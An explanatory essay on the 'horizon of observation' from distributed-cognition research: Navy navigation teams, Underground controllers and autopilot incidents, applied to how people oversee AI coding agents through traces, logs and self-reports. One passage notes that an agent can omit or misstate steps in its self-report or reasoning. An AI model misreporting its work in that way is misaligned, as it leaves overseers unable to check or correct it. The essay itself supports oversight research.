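# The horizon of observation in teams of people and AI agents

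## What a team member can see, and what an agent's software holds

A horizon of observation is the part of a team's activity that a given member can see or hear while working. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins used the term in his studies of how crews navigate large ships, and other researchers have since applied it to ambulance control and nurse training. The idea is also relevant to teams with AI agents, because the agents work inside software and people see that work mostly through a screen.

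In a primary care clinic, for example, a nurse needs to know when the doctor is free to hear about the next patient and which examination rooms are empty. If the nurse's desk faces the corridor, the nurse can tell by glancing at the doors. If a refit puts the desk behind a wall, somebody has to tell the nurse, or the nurse has to get up and look. *Designing for Effective and Safe Multidisciplinary Primary Care Teamwork*, a paper on clinic layout, describes how staff learn much of what their team needs by observing the activity around them.

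Work is visible when colleagues can perceive it being done and use what they perceive. An open tool lets onlookers see what its user is doing with it. A chart on a shared table does this, but the same chart on a phone in someone's hand shows onlookers very little. According to AcaWiki's summary of his 1990 chapter *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins held that open tools and open interaction help members of a navigation team see each other's work and step in.

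### Hutchins and distributed cognition

Hutchins, an experienced racing-yacht navigator, began the ship studies in 1984 as a civilian scientist at a US Navy research centre in San Diego. He had meant to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recalls realising only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the team.

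The theory that grew out of this work is distributed cognition. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) study all the elements that take part together in a process, so their unit of study may be a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit. Most research on thinking studies the individual mind. They describe three ways the process can be distributed: across the members of a group, between people's heads and the material things they use, and through time, so that the products of earlier events change later ones. A shopping list is an example of the last two, because someone writes it at home and then reads it in the shop instead of relying on memory alone.

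If people in a team remember and check things partly through one another, what each person can perceive of the others is part of how the team thinks. Hollan and colleagues treat social organisation as a form of cognitive architecture, since it largely determines how information flows through a group. On this view, two teams of equally able people could catch different numbers of errors because one sits round a table and the other works in separate rooms.

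The theory can also apply to teams whose members are not in the same room, but *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) notes that remote teams are harder to keep informed because their members communicate through technology and often work at different times. Both conditions are common when a person hands a task to an agent and returns to it later. Researchers who study coding agents have begun to draw on this tradition. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on monitoring several coding agents at once, cites both the paper by Hollan and colleagues and Hutchins's research on cockpits.

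### One small request, from prompt to final message

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its context, runs its tools, keeps its memory and displays its progress.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to change the dates in the sales export so that they start with the year instead of the day. The scaffold first combines standing instructions from its maker, any instructions the shop's developers keep in the project, and the request into one text. It puts this text into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one time.

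The model returns reasoning, which is text that works towards the next step, and a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format for the scaffold to carry out. Here the call is a search for the code that writes dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the context window and sends the whole text to the model again. The result contains one date function, which is used in the sales export and in the invoices that the shop e-mails to its customers.

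The next calls open the file, change one line of the date function and run the export tests, which pass. The model then returns a message with no tool call, and the scaffold treats that as the end of the task. In this message, the agent reports that the sales export now writes the year first and that the export tests pass. An agent's final message about what it did is called its self-report.

When a long task fills the context window, the scaffold can have the model summarize the session and continue from the summary. Some scaffolds also keep memory notes that the agent writes for later sessions. An agent may also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of the task, usually with its own context. The first agent may then receive only the subagent's final message, while the subagent's earlier steps stay in a separate transcript.

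Intermediate state is everything the scaffold holds between the request and the result. The table lists the main items, along with the file changes and self-report that the task ends with.

| Item | Who or what produces it | In the date request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The scaffold's maker, the shop's developers, the user | Coding rules and the request itself |
| Context window | The scaffold, at each step | All the text that goes to the model |
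| Files read | Whoever wrote the files | The file with the date function |
| Reasoning | The model | Text about where to make the change |
| Tool calls | The model | Search, open, edit, run tests |
| Tool results | The tools | Two uses of the function; passing tests |
| Memory notes | The model | Perhaps a line on where the date function is |
| Context summaries | The model, when the window fills | None |
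| Subagent transcripts | The subagent and its tools | None |
| File changes | The model, through an editing tool | One altered line |
| Self-report | The model | A sentence about the export |

The middle column matters when somebody wants to check what happened. The model writes the reasoning, notes, summaries and self-report, and can omit or misstate a step in any of them. The scaffold, not the model, records the tool calls in the action log. A user normally sees a trace, which is the account of the agent's steps that the scaffold displays, rather than the full log or all of the model's prose. A designer can build a trace from the action log, the model's prose or both.

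These items are text, so even a complete set would leave out the numerical computation inside the model that produced the text. The agent also has a limited view of the work. If the accounts department agreed at a meeting that invoice dates must keep the day first, and nobody wrote this down in the project, the agreement does not reach the agent's context window.

### Recorded, available, displayed, looked at

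The nurse in the clinic learns that a room is free by seeing the doctor walk out of it, which takes no extra effort from the doctor. An agent's search through a set of files makes no sound and moves nothing, so people can notice it only if a programmer has written code to display it and they look at the screen. For any item of intermediate state, it is therefore worth asking separately whether the scaffold records it, whether the user can get it on request, whether the screen displays it by default, and whether anyone looked at it.

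In the online shop, the search result showing the two uses of the date function is the important item. The agent changed the function itself, so the invoices now carry the new date format too, which nobody wanted. The scaffold recorded the full result, but by default the screen displays only the number of matches. The matches themselves are available on request, by clicking the line in the trace that reports the search. The developer, who was answering e-mail in the meantime, reads the self-report, glances at the altered line and accepts the change.

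The record contained the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the error, but nobody saw it. The developer looked at the altered line, but a line inside a date function doesn't show who else uses the function. The self-report contained no false statements, since the export does write the year first and its tests do pass.

The remedy depends on where an item was lost. If the scaffold never stored the search result, someone has to change what it stores. If the result is hidden behind a click, a designer could show it without one. If it was on the screen but the developer was busy with something else, more logging will not help, and a longer display might make things worse by giving the developer more to skip.

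Items do not always drop out in that order. A company that runs a model may keep the full reasoning but pass on only a summary, so the user cannot get the rest. A progress message may appear on the screen for a second without the scaffold saving it. The horizon of observation clearly includes what the screen displays while the developer works. An item that the developer must click to see is at its edge, and a log file in a folder that the developer has never opened is, in practice, outside it.

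A team member can also look at something without understanding it. *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins's analysis of mistakes in ship navigation, lists four conditions for detecting an error: access to it, knowledge of the process, attention, and a perspective from which it looks wrong. A new developer might open the search result, see the word "invoices" and think nothing of it, while the colleague who answers customers' questions about their bills would probably question it.

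### An item in an analyst's checklist

Distributed cognition at first gave its users little guidance on what to look for in a workplace. Furniss and colleagues (2019), in *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, cite criticisms that the theory is too unstructured to apply easily and does not explicitly name its own concepts. In 2006, Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss offered a remedy called DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork), which turns the theory's ideas into named principles that an observer can check one by one against a real workplace. It groups these principles under models of the workplace, and Furniss and colleagues list five: information flow, artefacts, social roles, physical layout and evolution over time.

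*Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments* (Vatral, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) lists eighteen principles compiled from Blandford and Furniss. The sixth is horizon of observation, summarized as "The information that can be seen or heard by a person". According to the paper, it is closely related to situation awareness and influences it. Situation awareness, the fifth principle, is that people need to be informed of, and to understand, what has happened, what is going on and what is planned.

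The DiCoT summary's wording is broader than that of Seifert and Hutchins, who explain the horizon of observation as "who has access to what behavior of others". The summary covers information from any source, not only what colleagues do, so it is easy to apply to a screen full of agent output. In the online shop, the developer read the agent's self-report, so by the DiCoT wording that information was within the horizon. By the older wording the developer had seen almost nothing, because the report only described the agent's behaviour, which was the search, the edit and the choice of which tests to run.

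*Using PVS to support the analysis of distributed cognition systems* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2015) describes one way to set the limits of a DiCoT model of a workplace, which is to include whatever individuals can physically hear, see or have access to while they act. On a ship's bridge, a sailor who has access to a colleague's spoken report can hear it. A developer working with a coding agent, however, can see a short trace of its work but may have access to the entire action log. An analyst who treats seeing and having access as equivalent will conclude that the team can observe the agent's work, when hardly anyone looks at it.

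DiCoT studies have found more exact ways to describe parts of what a team member can see. Masci and colleagues re-analysed a study of the London Ambulance Service with PVS, a program that checks whether a formal description is consistent. With this method an analyst can specify the limits of what a display can show, such as the largest number of emergency calls that fits on a digital board. Vatral and colleagues came closer to recording what people look at, in a small study that combined video, speech and eye-tracking data from nursing students treating a computer-controlled manikin. Research on agents needs similar evidence, such as which parts of a trace people opened and how long they spent on them, because the action log contains only the agent's side of the interaction.

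When an agent does the work and people see less of it, they may miss errors and learn less. The developer who accepted the date change showed overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and customers may find the mistake first. A junior developer who had searched for the date function by hand would have come across the invoices on the way and known about the connection the next time.

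## The navigation team on a US Navy ship

Hutchins explains in *Learning to navigate* (1993) that one person can keep track of a Navy ship's position for most of a voyage. When the ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team does them together.

The main ship in *Cognition in the Wild* is a helicopter transport that Hutchins calls the USS Palau. This name and the sailors' names are pseudonyms, but he transcribed their talk directly from audio recordings.

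### One position fix

The team's basic job is to fix the ship's position, which means working out where the ship is and marking it on the chart. In *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Charles Bazerman describes a team of up to ten people who usually do this every three minutes.

Two bearing takers stand on the wings, the platforms on either side of the bridge. Each has a telescopic sight containing a compass scale. A bearing is the direction of a landmark in degrees clockwise from north, so a landmark due east has a bearing of 090. When someone on the shared telephone circuit gives the signal, the two of them sight three landmarks the team has already chosen and report each bearing over the circuit as three digits.

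On the bridge, the bearing recorder writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the number on a hoey, an arm with a protractor attached, and uses it to draw a line on the chart through the landmark at that angle. The ship must be somewhere on this line, which navigators call a line of position. The plotter does the same for the other two bearings, and the ship is where the lines meet. Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the water's depth. The navigator and an assistant supervise, read the charts and logs, and give orders to the helmsman.

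Each of these people has a different horizon of observation:

| Team member | Sees | Hears |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | Landmarks on one side of the ship, and the scale in the sight | The telephone circuit, including the other bearing taker |
| Bearing recorder | The bearing log | The telephone circuit, and talk on the bridge |
| Plotter | The chart and the lines on it | The bearings as the recorder repeats them |
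| Navigator and assistant | The chart and the logs | Talk on the bridge |

The bearing takers can't see the chart, and the plotter can't see through their sights. Senior members may understand everybody's job, but as Bazerman points out, nobody is aware of everything going on at any moment.

The team members work a short distance apart. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a University of St Andrews summary of the ship study, places them in four connected areas: the charthouse, the pilothouse and the two sighting positions. Senior sailors can oversee the others' work, help with it or do it themselves if necessary.

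Some of the work leaves no record. The reading in a bearing taker's sight disappears when the bearing taker turns to the next landmark. If the bearing taker reads 010 where the scale shows 000, the team will log 010 and draw the line on the chart to match. The log accurately records what the bearing taker reported, but nobody can check that report against what the scale showed.

### Why the team takes three bearings

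Any two lines of position are enough to give a location, but the team always uses three. A simple case shows why.

Suppose a lighthouse stands 2 nautical miles due north of a ship, at a bearing of 000, and a water tower stands due east, at 090. The bearing taker misreads the lighthouse's bearing by 10 degrees and reports 010. The plotter draws a line through the lighthouse at that angle. Level with the ship, the line is about 0.35 nautical miles (2 × tan 10°), or roughly 650 metres, too far west. The line from the water tower is correct. Any two lines that aren't parallel cross at a single point, so the plotter can mark a fix 650 metres from the ship's actual position without seeing any sign of the error on the chart.

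A third landmark makes the error visible. If a chimney stands to the north-east, at 045, its line crosses the water tower's line at the ship's true position and the bad lighthouse line about 0.6 nautical miles south-west of there. The three lines enclose a triangle whose longest side measures more than 5 centimetres on a 1:20,000 harbour chart. Lines from three correct bearings would have met at one point or very close to it.

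Seifert and Hutchins explain that the lines in a real fix normally form a small triangle, which grows if one of them is wrong. The plotter can therefore check the bearing takers' work without extra effort, because drawing the lines is already the plotter's job.

A large triangle shows that something is wrong but not which bearing is at fault, so someone has to take the sightings again or find other evidence, such as a measured depth that doesn't match the chart. The check can also miss small mistakes. Misreading the lighthouse by 1 degree would move the line by only about 65 metres. A ship travelling at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour) covers about 50 metres in ten seconds, so even correct bearings leave a similar gap if the bearing takers are a little slow.

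### Open tools and open interactions

The triangle is on a chart that several people can see, so someone other than the plotter can notice it. The chart is an open tool, and people on the bridge can also hear much of what others say.

The calculation of a ship's speed, an example from Hutchins's 1990 chapter (summarized by AcaWiki), helps show what makes a tool open. A sailor can work out speed with algebra on paper, a calculator, a nautical slide rule, or a nomogram, which is a printed set of scales read by laying a straight edge across them. The sailor can also use the three-minute rule, which divides the number of yards the ship covers in three minutes by 100 to give its rough speed in knots. A ship that covers 1,000 yards between two fixes three minutes apart is doing about 10 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is a little over 2,000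 yards.

Hutchins used these tools to argue that good tools make the answer to a hard problem easy to see. The tools also differ in what they show to other people. If a calculator displays the number 10, an onlooker can't tell whether the user typed in the right distance. On a nomogram, an onlooker can see the distance, the time and the speed together, because the straight edge lies across all three. With the three-minute rule, anyone at the chart can measure the gap between the last two fixes and do the division in their head.

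Even a chart is open only if people can see the relevant part of it. *The American Practical Navigator*, a navigation manual, warns against folding important information out of sight when folding a chart to fit the table. The distance scale, the whole planned track and any important warnings should stay visible.

An interaction is open when people other than the two involved can follow it. The recorder repeats each bearing aloud for the plotter, and the navigator can hear it too. If the bearing taker on the left side of the ship asks which of two towers to sight, the one on the right hears the question and the answer because they share the telephone circuit. A private line from each wing to the plotter would carry the same bearings, but no one else could listen.

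This openness is useful partly because people don't keep strictly to their own jobs. According to AcaWiki, the real division of labour on the bridge was very different from the official one, and sailors often helped each other. To do that, they first had to notice that a colleague was having difficulty.

### Four conditions for catching an error

It was from watching these teams that Seifert and Hutchins drew their four conditions for detecting an error: access, knowledge, attention and perspective.

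Access means that the person can perceive the mistaken behaviour or some indication of it. The plotter can't see the bearing taker misread the scale, but seeing the triangle is enough. The team can catch more errors when people do more of their work where others can see or overhear it.

The person also needs to know how the work is done, or at least have some expectation about the result, in order to have something to compare it with. Sometimes this takes more knowledge than it seems to. The recorder, for example, has the previous bearings in the log, but a jump of 10 degrees may not stand out. A ship heading east at 10 knots moves half a nautical mile between fixes, which alone changes the bearing of a lighthouse 2 miles to the north by about 14 degrees. To recognise the bad bearing, the recorder would have to know roughly how much it should have changed.

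Attention is the condition that depends most on how busy people are. Sailors caught many of the errors that Seifert and Hutchins observed because they were watching those around them and seemed to feel responsible for any part of the work they could contribute to. Under a heavy workload, people make more errors because of stress and have less time to watch for other people's.

Perspective is how a person thinks of what they are looking at. A bearing taker may see a bearing as only three digits on a scale, and can do the job well without thinking about the direction they represent. The plotter has to turn the same digits back into a direction. Seifert and Hutchins describe bearing takers as often working like meter readers, passing on numbers they could have recognised as wrong if they had thought about the direction.

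Perspective differs a little from the other conditions because it changes which errors stand out, whereas a person without access can't detect the error at all. The bearing taker who reports 010 is looking straight at the lighthouse and knows how to read a compass, but might notice the mistake by thinking that the ship is heading east and the lighthouse is directly off its left side, so the bearing should be close to north.

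Seifert and Hutchins suggest a change to the equipment that would encourage this thought. The compass display in use showed only part of the scale, and they propose showing the full 360 degrees so that the bearing taker sees each number as a direction among others. They also warn that someone who knows what the reading ought to be may be more inclined to see that number. A bearing taker who only reads digits will report some absurd bearings, but has no expectations that could bias the reading.

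The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same set of reviews, recalls a similar difference of perspective in the old quarrel between navigator and skipper on a small sailing boat. The navigator in the cabin knows from the chart that there should be a buoy straight ahead, but the skipper on deck can't see one. Either of them could be wrong, and they find out only by comparing the chart with what the skipper sees.

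### Promotion along the path of the data

On the ships, access and knowledge tended to go together because of how the Navy trained its navigators. New members of the team started with the simplest jobs, which involved gathering data, such as taking bearings. As they became more skilled, they moved on to processing the data, and newer sailors took their places.

Sailors usually learn the team's jobs in the order that a bearing passes through them, from the sight to the log to the chart. The plotter has therefore usually taken bearings before and knows which mistakes are easy to make on the wing, such as sighting the wrong tower or misreading the scale. When the plotter sees a large triangle on the chart, they can ask the bearing taker a useful question straight away.

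Seifert and Hutchins call this an alignment between the career path and the path of information. They think it creates especially good conditions for detecting and diagnosing errors. They add that teamwork doesn't require it, and that nobody seems to have planned it on the ships.

Hutchins also noted that team members' knowledge overlaps. In the 1990 chapter, as quoted by AcaWiki, he wrote that this distribution of knowledge made the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure". If one sailor makes a mistake or can't keep up, there is probably someone nearby who used to do that job.

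*Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide from the University of California, San Diego, highlights the 1995 book's point that the team's computational dependencies line up with its social ones. The plotter depends on the bearing takers for numbers and is also senior to them. This probably makes it easier to question a number, since the plotter can ask for a bearing again without challenging a superior.

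The alignment protects the team in one direction only. A new bearing taker has never plotted a fix, so is less likely to recognise a mistake in one when overhearing the plotter and the navigator discuss it. A team would also lose the benefit if it recruited plotters who had never taken bearings. They would know from the same triangle that something was wrong, but would have much less idea of what had happened on the wing.

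### "Back to harbor at 1600"

Much of the training also happens through mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins argue that a team like this can never eliminate error, because experienced people leave and their replacements can generally learn to work with the others only by doing it. The team has to produce a correct position every few minutes while training these replacements.

One example shows how a colleague can use an error to teach. At 1200, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice navigator, "How far west shall we go to get back to harbor at 1600?" The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour, then marked off four of these lengths on the chart, starting from the harbour entrance. The last mark was far to the west of the ship.

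The original account doesn't include distances, so the ones in this example are invented. If the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 nautical miles from the entrance, the novice's mark is 40 miles from the entrance and 30 miles beyond the ship. The ship would reach the mark at 1500, then need four more hours to get back to the entrance, arriving at 1900, three hours late.

The novice should have first subtracted the one hour needed to get home from the ship's present position, which leaves three of the four hours. The ship can spend half of that time going further west, and needs the other half to cover the same distance back. It should continue for an hour and a half, turn round at 1330 when it is 25 miles from the entrance, and arrive at 1600. In general, a ship that is *d* miles from harbour, moves at *v* knots and has *T* hours can keep going for (*T* − *d*/*v*)/2 hours before turning back.

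A more experienced quartermaster (a sailor who specialises in navigation) was watching and objected that someone with a 1600 deadline was "not going to go west from now until he hits this point". His objection showed the novice that the answer was wrong and pointed to the reason. The mark on the chart was as far away as a ship could be at noon and still get home by 1600, but the novice had left out the time it would take to reach the mark.

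Seifert and Hutchins use the example to show that diagnosing an error can mean reconstructing how someone else was thinking. In their reading, the novice had started by solving a more familiar problem, how far the ship is from a given place, and didn't know how to connect it to the question. He knew how to measure a distance on the chart and convert it to miles. An expert who recognises this can explain just the connection he is missing.

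The quartermaster could do this because the novice was working on a chart, where his four equal steps from the harbour entrance showed fairly clearly what he was thinking. If the novice had done the sum in his head and said "thirty miles", the quartermaster might have known the answer was wrong, but he would have had to ask how the novice got it. The paper doesn't record whether the novice went on to find the right answer, so the example shows how a correction can teach something, but not whether the novice learned it.

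### Corrections that other people hear

Some of the corrections that Seifert and Hutchins observed were just complaints or calls to do better. A sailor who notices an error usually has their own job to do, with another fix due in three minutes, and may have no time to explain. Yet an explanation is most useful at or near the moment of the mistake, while everyone can still see the details. When nobody corrects an error, the person who made it gets more practice at doing the task wrong.

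A novice can learn something about what the task requires even from a correction without an explanation. This matters for the parts of navigation that experts find hard to put into words. A novice may hear several times that a particular set of landmarks is no good, and gradually work out that the lines from them cross at too shallow an angle to give a precise position.

Other people can also learn from a correction if it is within their horizon of observation. When the recorder tells one bearing taker over the telephone circuit that the last bearing looks wrong, the other bearing taker hears it too and may avoid the same mistake. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that novices benefit from seeing other people's errors, seeing how colleagues correct them, and helping to detect them. More experienced sailors may also learn to explain mistakes better by hearing how someone else explains them.

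A wider horizon therefore affects more than the current fix, because a sailor who overhears a correction today may need to make it next year. The ship studies don't settle how much people learn by watching compared with taking part.

This is also why Seifert and Hutchins don't treat the lowest possible error rate as the only goal. The psychologist Donald Norman had argued that designers should expect errors and make them easy to discover and undo. Seifert and Hutchins add that a team should be able to learn from them. The UCSD student guide to the 1995 book includes the question of why a team might be better off with some errors than with none. One answer is that a team that never made errors would get little practice at detecting and correcting them.

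### What the evidence consists of

In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, Hutchins recalls going to sea on a series of ships to study teams doing real navigation on the bridge rather than simulator exercises. He and Seifert took notes on every ship they observed, made extensive audio recordings on two, and made both audio and video recordings on another. Hutchins's years of experience as a navigator must have helped them recognise mistakes.

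Seifert and Hutchins report "surprisingly high rates of error", but say the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. All the teams worked satisfactorily, and someone who saw only the final positions wouldn't have suspected how many mistakes had been made. They presented the same findings at the Cognitive Science Society's conference in 1989 and published a longer article on the subject, *Error as opportunity*, in 1992.

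However, the original report doesn't give the number of errors per fix or the share that the team caught. "Virtually all" also depends on what the researchers could notice, since they could also have missed an error that everyone on the bridge missed.

The study also had no comparison group. Nobody compared similar crews, some with private telephone lines or a screen round the chart table, to see whether more errors got through. The low rate of error in the final positions could have several causes. The plotter would find many bad bearings from the triangle even if nobody overheard anything. Seifert and Hutchins write that many errors were found in the plotting and many others because people were watching their neighbours, but they don't say how many were found each way.

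People outside the bridge team also checked the ship's position. On the gCaptain forum, a mariner who was on the bridges of US Navy ships between 1972 and 1987 writes that Hutchins's 1990 chapter clearly explains the work as he saw it done. He adds that the chapter doesn't mention a second team, which plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly got worse. Another member replies that the 1995 book does mention the centre where that team worked.

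Hutchins's interpretation has changed over the years. He later acknowledged that critics had faulted *Cognition in the Wild* for saying so little about the people in it compared with their tools. He then digitised his old video recordings and analysed them again. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, he describes his hypothesis that the team coped well with disruptions partly because of how navigators use their bodies as they work. If he is right, an onlooker on the bridge also learns from how a colleague moves, which a written log doesn't record.

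Ship navigation is also unusually regular work. Bazerman points to the naval regulations and standard training behind it, and to the long history of the instruments. A sailor who hears a bearing knows what should come next, because the same steps happened three minutes earlier. Someone who overhears a colleague doing an unfamiliar job once would know much less about what to expect, and the ship studies can't show how much a wide horizon of observation would help that person.

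The case for the horizon of observation therefore rests on detailed examples and a plausible account of how they work. This is good evidence that colleagues can catch errors by observing each other's work, but it doesn't show how many more they catch than they would if they could see less.

### What a wide horizon costs

Seifert and Hutchins name distraction as the first drawback of seeing and hearing more of other people's work. A bearing taker who listens to every message on the circuit may catch a colleague's mistake, but may also miss the moment for the next sighting. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins used a computer simulation to explore how patterns of communication affect a group. To his surprise, the results suggested that more communication is not always better.

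Sharing knowledge also takes extra training and labour. For the plotter to diagnose a bearing taker's mistake, the Navy has to train at least two people to take bearings, although only one of them is now doing it. An apprenticeship, in which two people do one person's job, makes it easier to give a proper explanation but uses more labour. On the bridge, everyone has a separate task, so the team gets more done but the explanations are shorter.

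Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the team and takes no part in the calculations. The evaluator monitors how the sailors work and how good the result is, including whether the position on the chart matches what is visible outside. The bearing takers and the plotter may be too busy with their own tasks to make that comparison reliably. Seifert and Hutchins see the same arrangement in the role of a ship's captain or the senior captain in an airline cockpit.

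An evaluator with nothing to calculate has attention to spare when the ship is in a difficult channel and the others have none. But the team loses a skilled worker whose help might have reduced the pressure on the others and prevented some of their mistakes. Separate evaluation can also be slow. On one ship, Seifert and Hutchins found that the team often discovered errors much later than it would have if someone had checked each step as it happened.

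Like the evaluator, a developer who reviews an agent's work is judging work they didn't do. The evaluator stands on the bridge and can watch the work as it happens. The developer in the online shop had the same responsibility but saw only one changed line and a short message after the agent had finished.

According to Seifert and Hutchins, whether a ship should have an evaluator and how much of the team's talk should go over a shared circuit depend on the conditions and the team's goals. They don't recommend a particular balance between these benefits and drawbacks, and they knew of no way to quantify the trade-offs.

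## A London Underground control room and a silent autopilot

Sailors on a Navy bridge overhear a lot simply because they share a telephone circuit. In London Underground's control rooms around 1990, staff also spoke and moved in ways that helped their colleagues notice what they were doing. Heath and Luff (1992) set out to describe these unwritten habits in *Collaboration and control*. An aircraft's autopilot gave no such cues, and the psychologist Donald Norman argued at about the same time that this silence was a cause of accidents.

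### The Bakerloo Line desk

AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of a 1991 conference paper by Heath and Luff, describes the control room for the Bakerloo Line. The team had two controllers, an information assistant and a trainee assistant, who sat two to a desk. The controller's main job was to manage the gaps between trains to keep the service on timetable. The information assistant made announcements to passengers and dealt with the stations. Heath and Luff watched the staff at work, interviewed them, and recorded audio and video.

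A controller and an assistant sat side by side at a console, according to the University of St Andrews' summary of the study. Each had displays showing the platforms and information about the trains. Both faced a fixed diagram of the line, on which lights came on as the trains moved. They also relied on a paper timetable, which the controller could mark with temporary changes when the service was badly disrupted.

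Their formal duties were separate, but almost anything one of them did could change what the other had to do. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) gives the example of a suspect package at a station. Staff may have to clear the station, take passengers off trains, close a section of the line and reschedule trains and crews. They all need compatible ideas of what is going on, but nobody has time to stop and brief everyone else.

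They managed this partly by adjusting their own work. When controllers spoke to a driver by radio, they said particular words so that colleagues could overhear anything relevant. While rescheduling trains, which the staff called "reformation", they talked through the changes aloud. AcaWiki describes a controller muttering numbers while altering the timetable so that the assistant could follow the reasoning. At other times, people stared noticeably at a display or raised their voices.

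Heath and Luff used an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman to explain these habits. A speaker can address a remark mainly to one person, such as the driver, while also shaping it for others within earshot. The assistant doesn't have to reply or even look up, and can carry on with something else if the remark turns out not to matter.

### Two episodes at the desk

Grinter retells one of the episodes in *From Workplace to Development*, a 1997 survey of workplace studies. The controller called a train driver and asked him to slow down. The assistant overheard the call and told passengers that the next train would be delayed. The assistant made the announcement without being asked by the controller or checking whether it was needed.

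For this to work, the assistant had to hear the request, know that a slower train would arrive late, and realise that passengers would want to be told. If the controller had texted the driver instead, the train would still have slowed down, but the controller would have had to tell the assistant separately. Until then, passengers would have waited without an explanation.

In the second episode, from AcaWiki, a crisis arose on the line while the controller was on the telephone. The assistant noticed the crisis, but the controller was not responding to it. Speaking up would have interrupted the call and might have seemed like telling the controller how to do the job, so the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, trying to attract the controller's attention.

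Of the four conditions for detecting an error, the controller had access to the displays and the knowledge to read them, but was paying attention to the call. The assistant's glances were a way to redirect that attention without taking over the controller's job. They also showed where to look, which a general alarm would not have done.

Heath and Luff argued that staff could interpret cues such as a glance only because they knew what had happened on the line that day, including earlier problems and timetable changes. Someone who had just walked in could have seen the same glance without knowing what it was about. Similarly, a developer who returns to a coding agent after an hour may find even an accurate message about the latest step hard to interpret without knowing the earlier steps.

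The staff also changed who did what as circumstances required. *Ghosts in the Network* (Rogers, 1992) cites Heath and Luff's finding that a flexible division of labour emerged during crises without anyone explicitly recognising it as a new strategy. Hutchins had seen something similar on ships, and *Collaboration and control* cites his 1990 chapter on navigation teams.

Heath and Luff warned that giving everyone a separate display could make colleagues less aware of each other, because a glance at a private screen wouldn't show what the person was concerned about. They based this prediction on watching people work and didn't compare rooms with different equipment. According to Grinter, researchers studying air traffic control similarly cautioned against letting controllers customise their screens, since controllers often glance at the next screen to see which aircraft may soon enter their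 airspace.

### What the autopilot leaves out

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) says he thinks the main trouble with automatic equipment is that it gives the people responsible for it too little feedback. He rejects the common view that accidents happen because engineers have automated too much. Norman wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work. The 1989 version is a report, and the society's journal published the paper in 1990.

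An autopilot works as a feedback loop, repeatedly comparing the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and making corrections. A pilot who flies by hand does the same thing and feels how much correction the aircraft needs. When the autopilot takes over, the pilot mainly sees the result, an aircraft flying normally.

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft into a slight roll to the right, and the autopilot can counter up to 10 units of this force. If the force grows by one unit a minute, the aircraft flies level for ten minutes and then starts to roll. By then the fault is severe, and the pilots may not have known about it because the autopilot was keeping the aircraft level. Someone flying by hand would probably have noticed after two or three minutes that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

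Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain handing over control in two ways, by switching on the autopilot or by asking the first officer to fly by hand. From the captain's point of view, both are a kind of automation, because someone or something else is flying the aircraft. But if a fault develops gradually, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark would give the captain a reason to investigate, even if the first officer didn't know the cause.

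Norman compares this with a paper mill described by the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff. Operators used to walk around the floor, where they could hear, smell and feel the machinery. After the mill was automated, they sat above the floor in a soundproof glass control room, whose meters and displays didn't give them the same information. Norman doesn't think the physical distance would matter much if the operators still knew the important facts about the process.

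He suggests that designers leave out feedback partly because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished the job once it does so. The pilots need to know how hard the device is working only because equipment sometimes fails or meets a situation the engineer didn't expect.

### Three incidents in the air

Norman's clearest example of silent compensation is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. In his account, the power loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet (about 9,600 metres) before they recovered control, and it was badly damaged.

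A captain reported the second case to NASA's voluntary safety reporting system in 1987. This time the second officer spoke up. Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, he said that all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2, but the level in tank 3 was falling. He didn't know why, and the captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing.

While the second officer was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported that a large amount of fuel was pouring from the wing. By then, the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms), and the autopilot had been compensating for it by turning the wheel. Norman thinks that if the crew had not noticed these signs, they might have discovered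 the leak much later, perhaps too late.

The wheel had been turning slowly in front of the pilots, where anyone in the cockpit could have seen it, so this case involves more than a lack of information. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a flight simulator. The second officer had read the accident report but still missed the wheel's position because he was occupied with normal cockpit work. The wheel was within the crew's horizon of observation, but nothing drew their attention to it.

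The third case, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The captain died, and the first officer and six passengers were seriously injured. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach and may have died of a heart attack before the crash. The first officer told investigators that he had made all but one of the required callouts, including warnings that the aircraft was too low, and that the captain had not acknowledged any of them.

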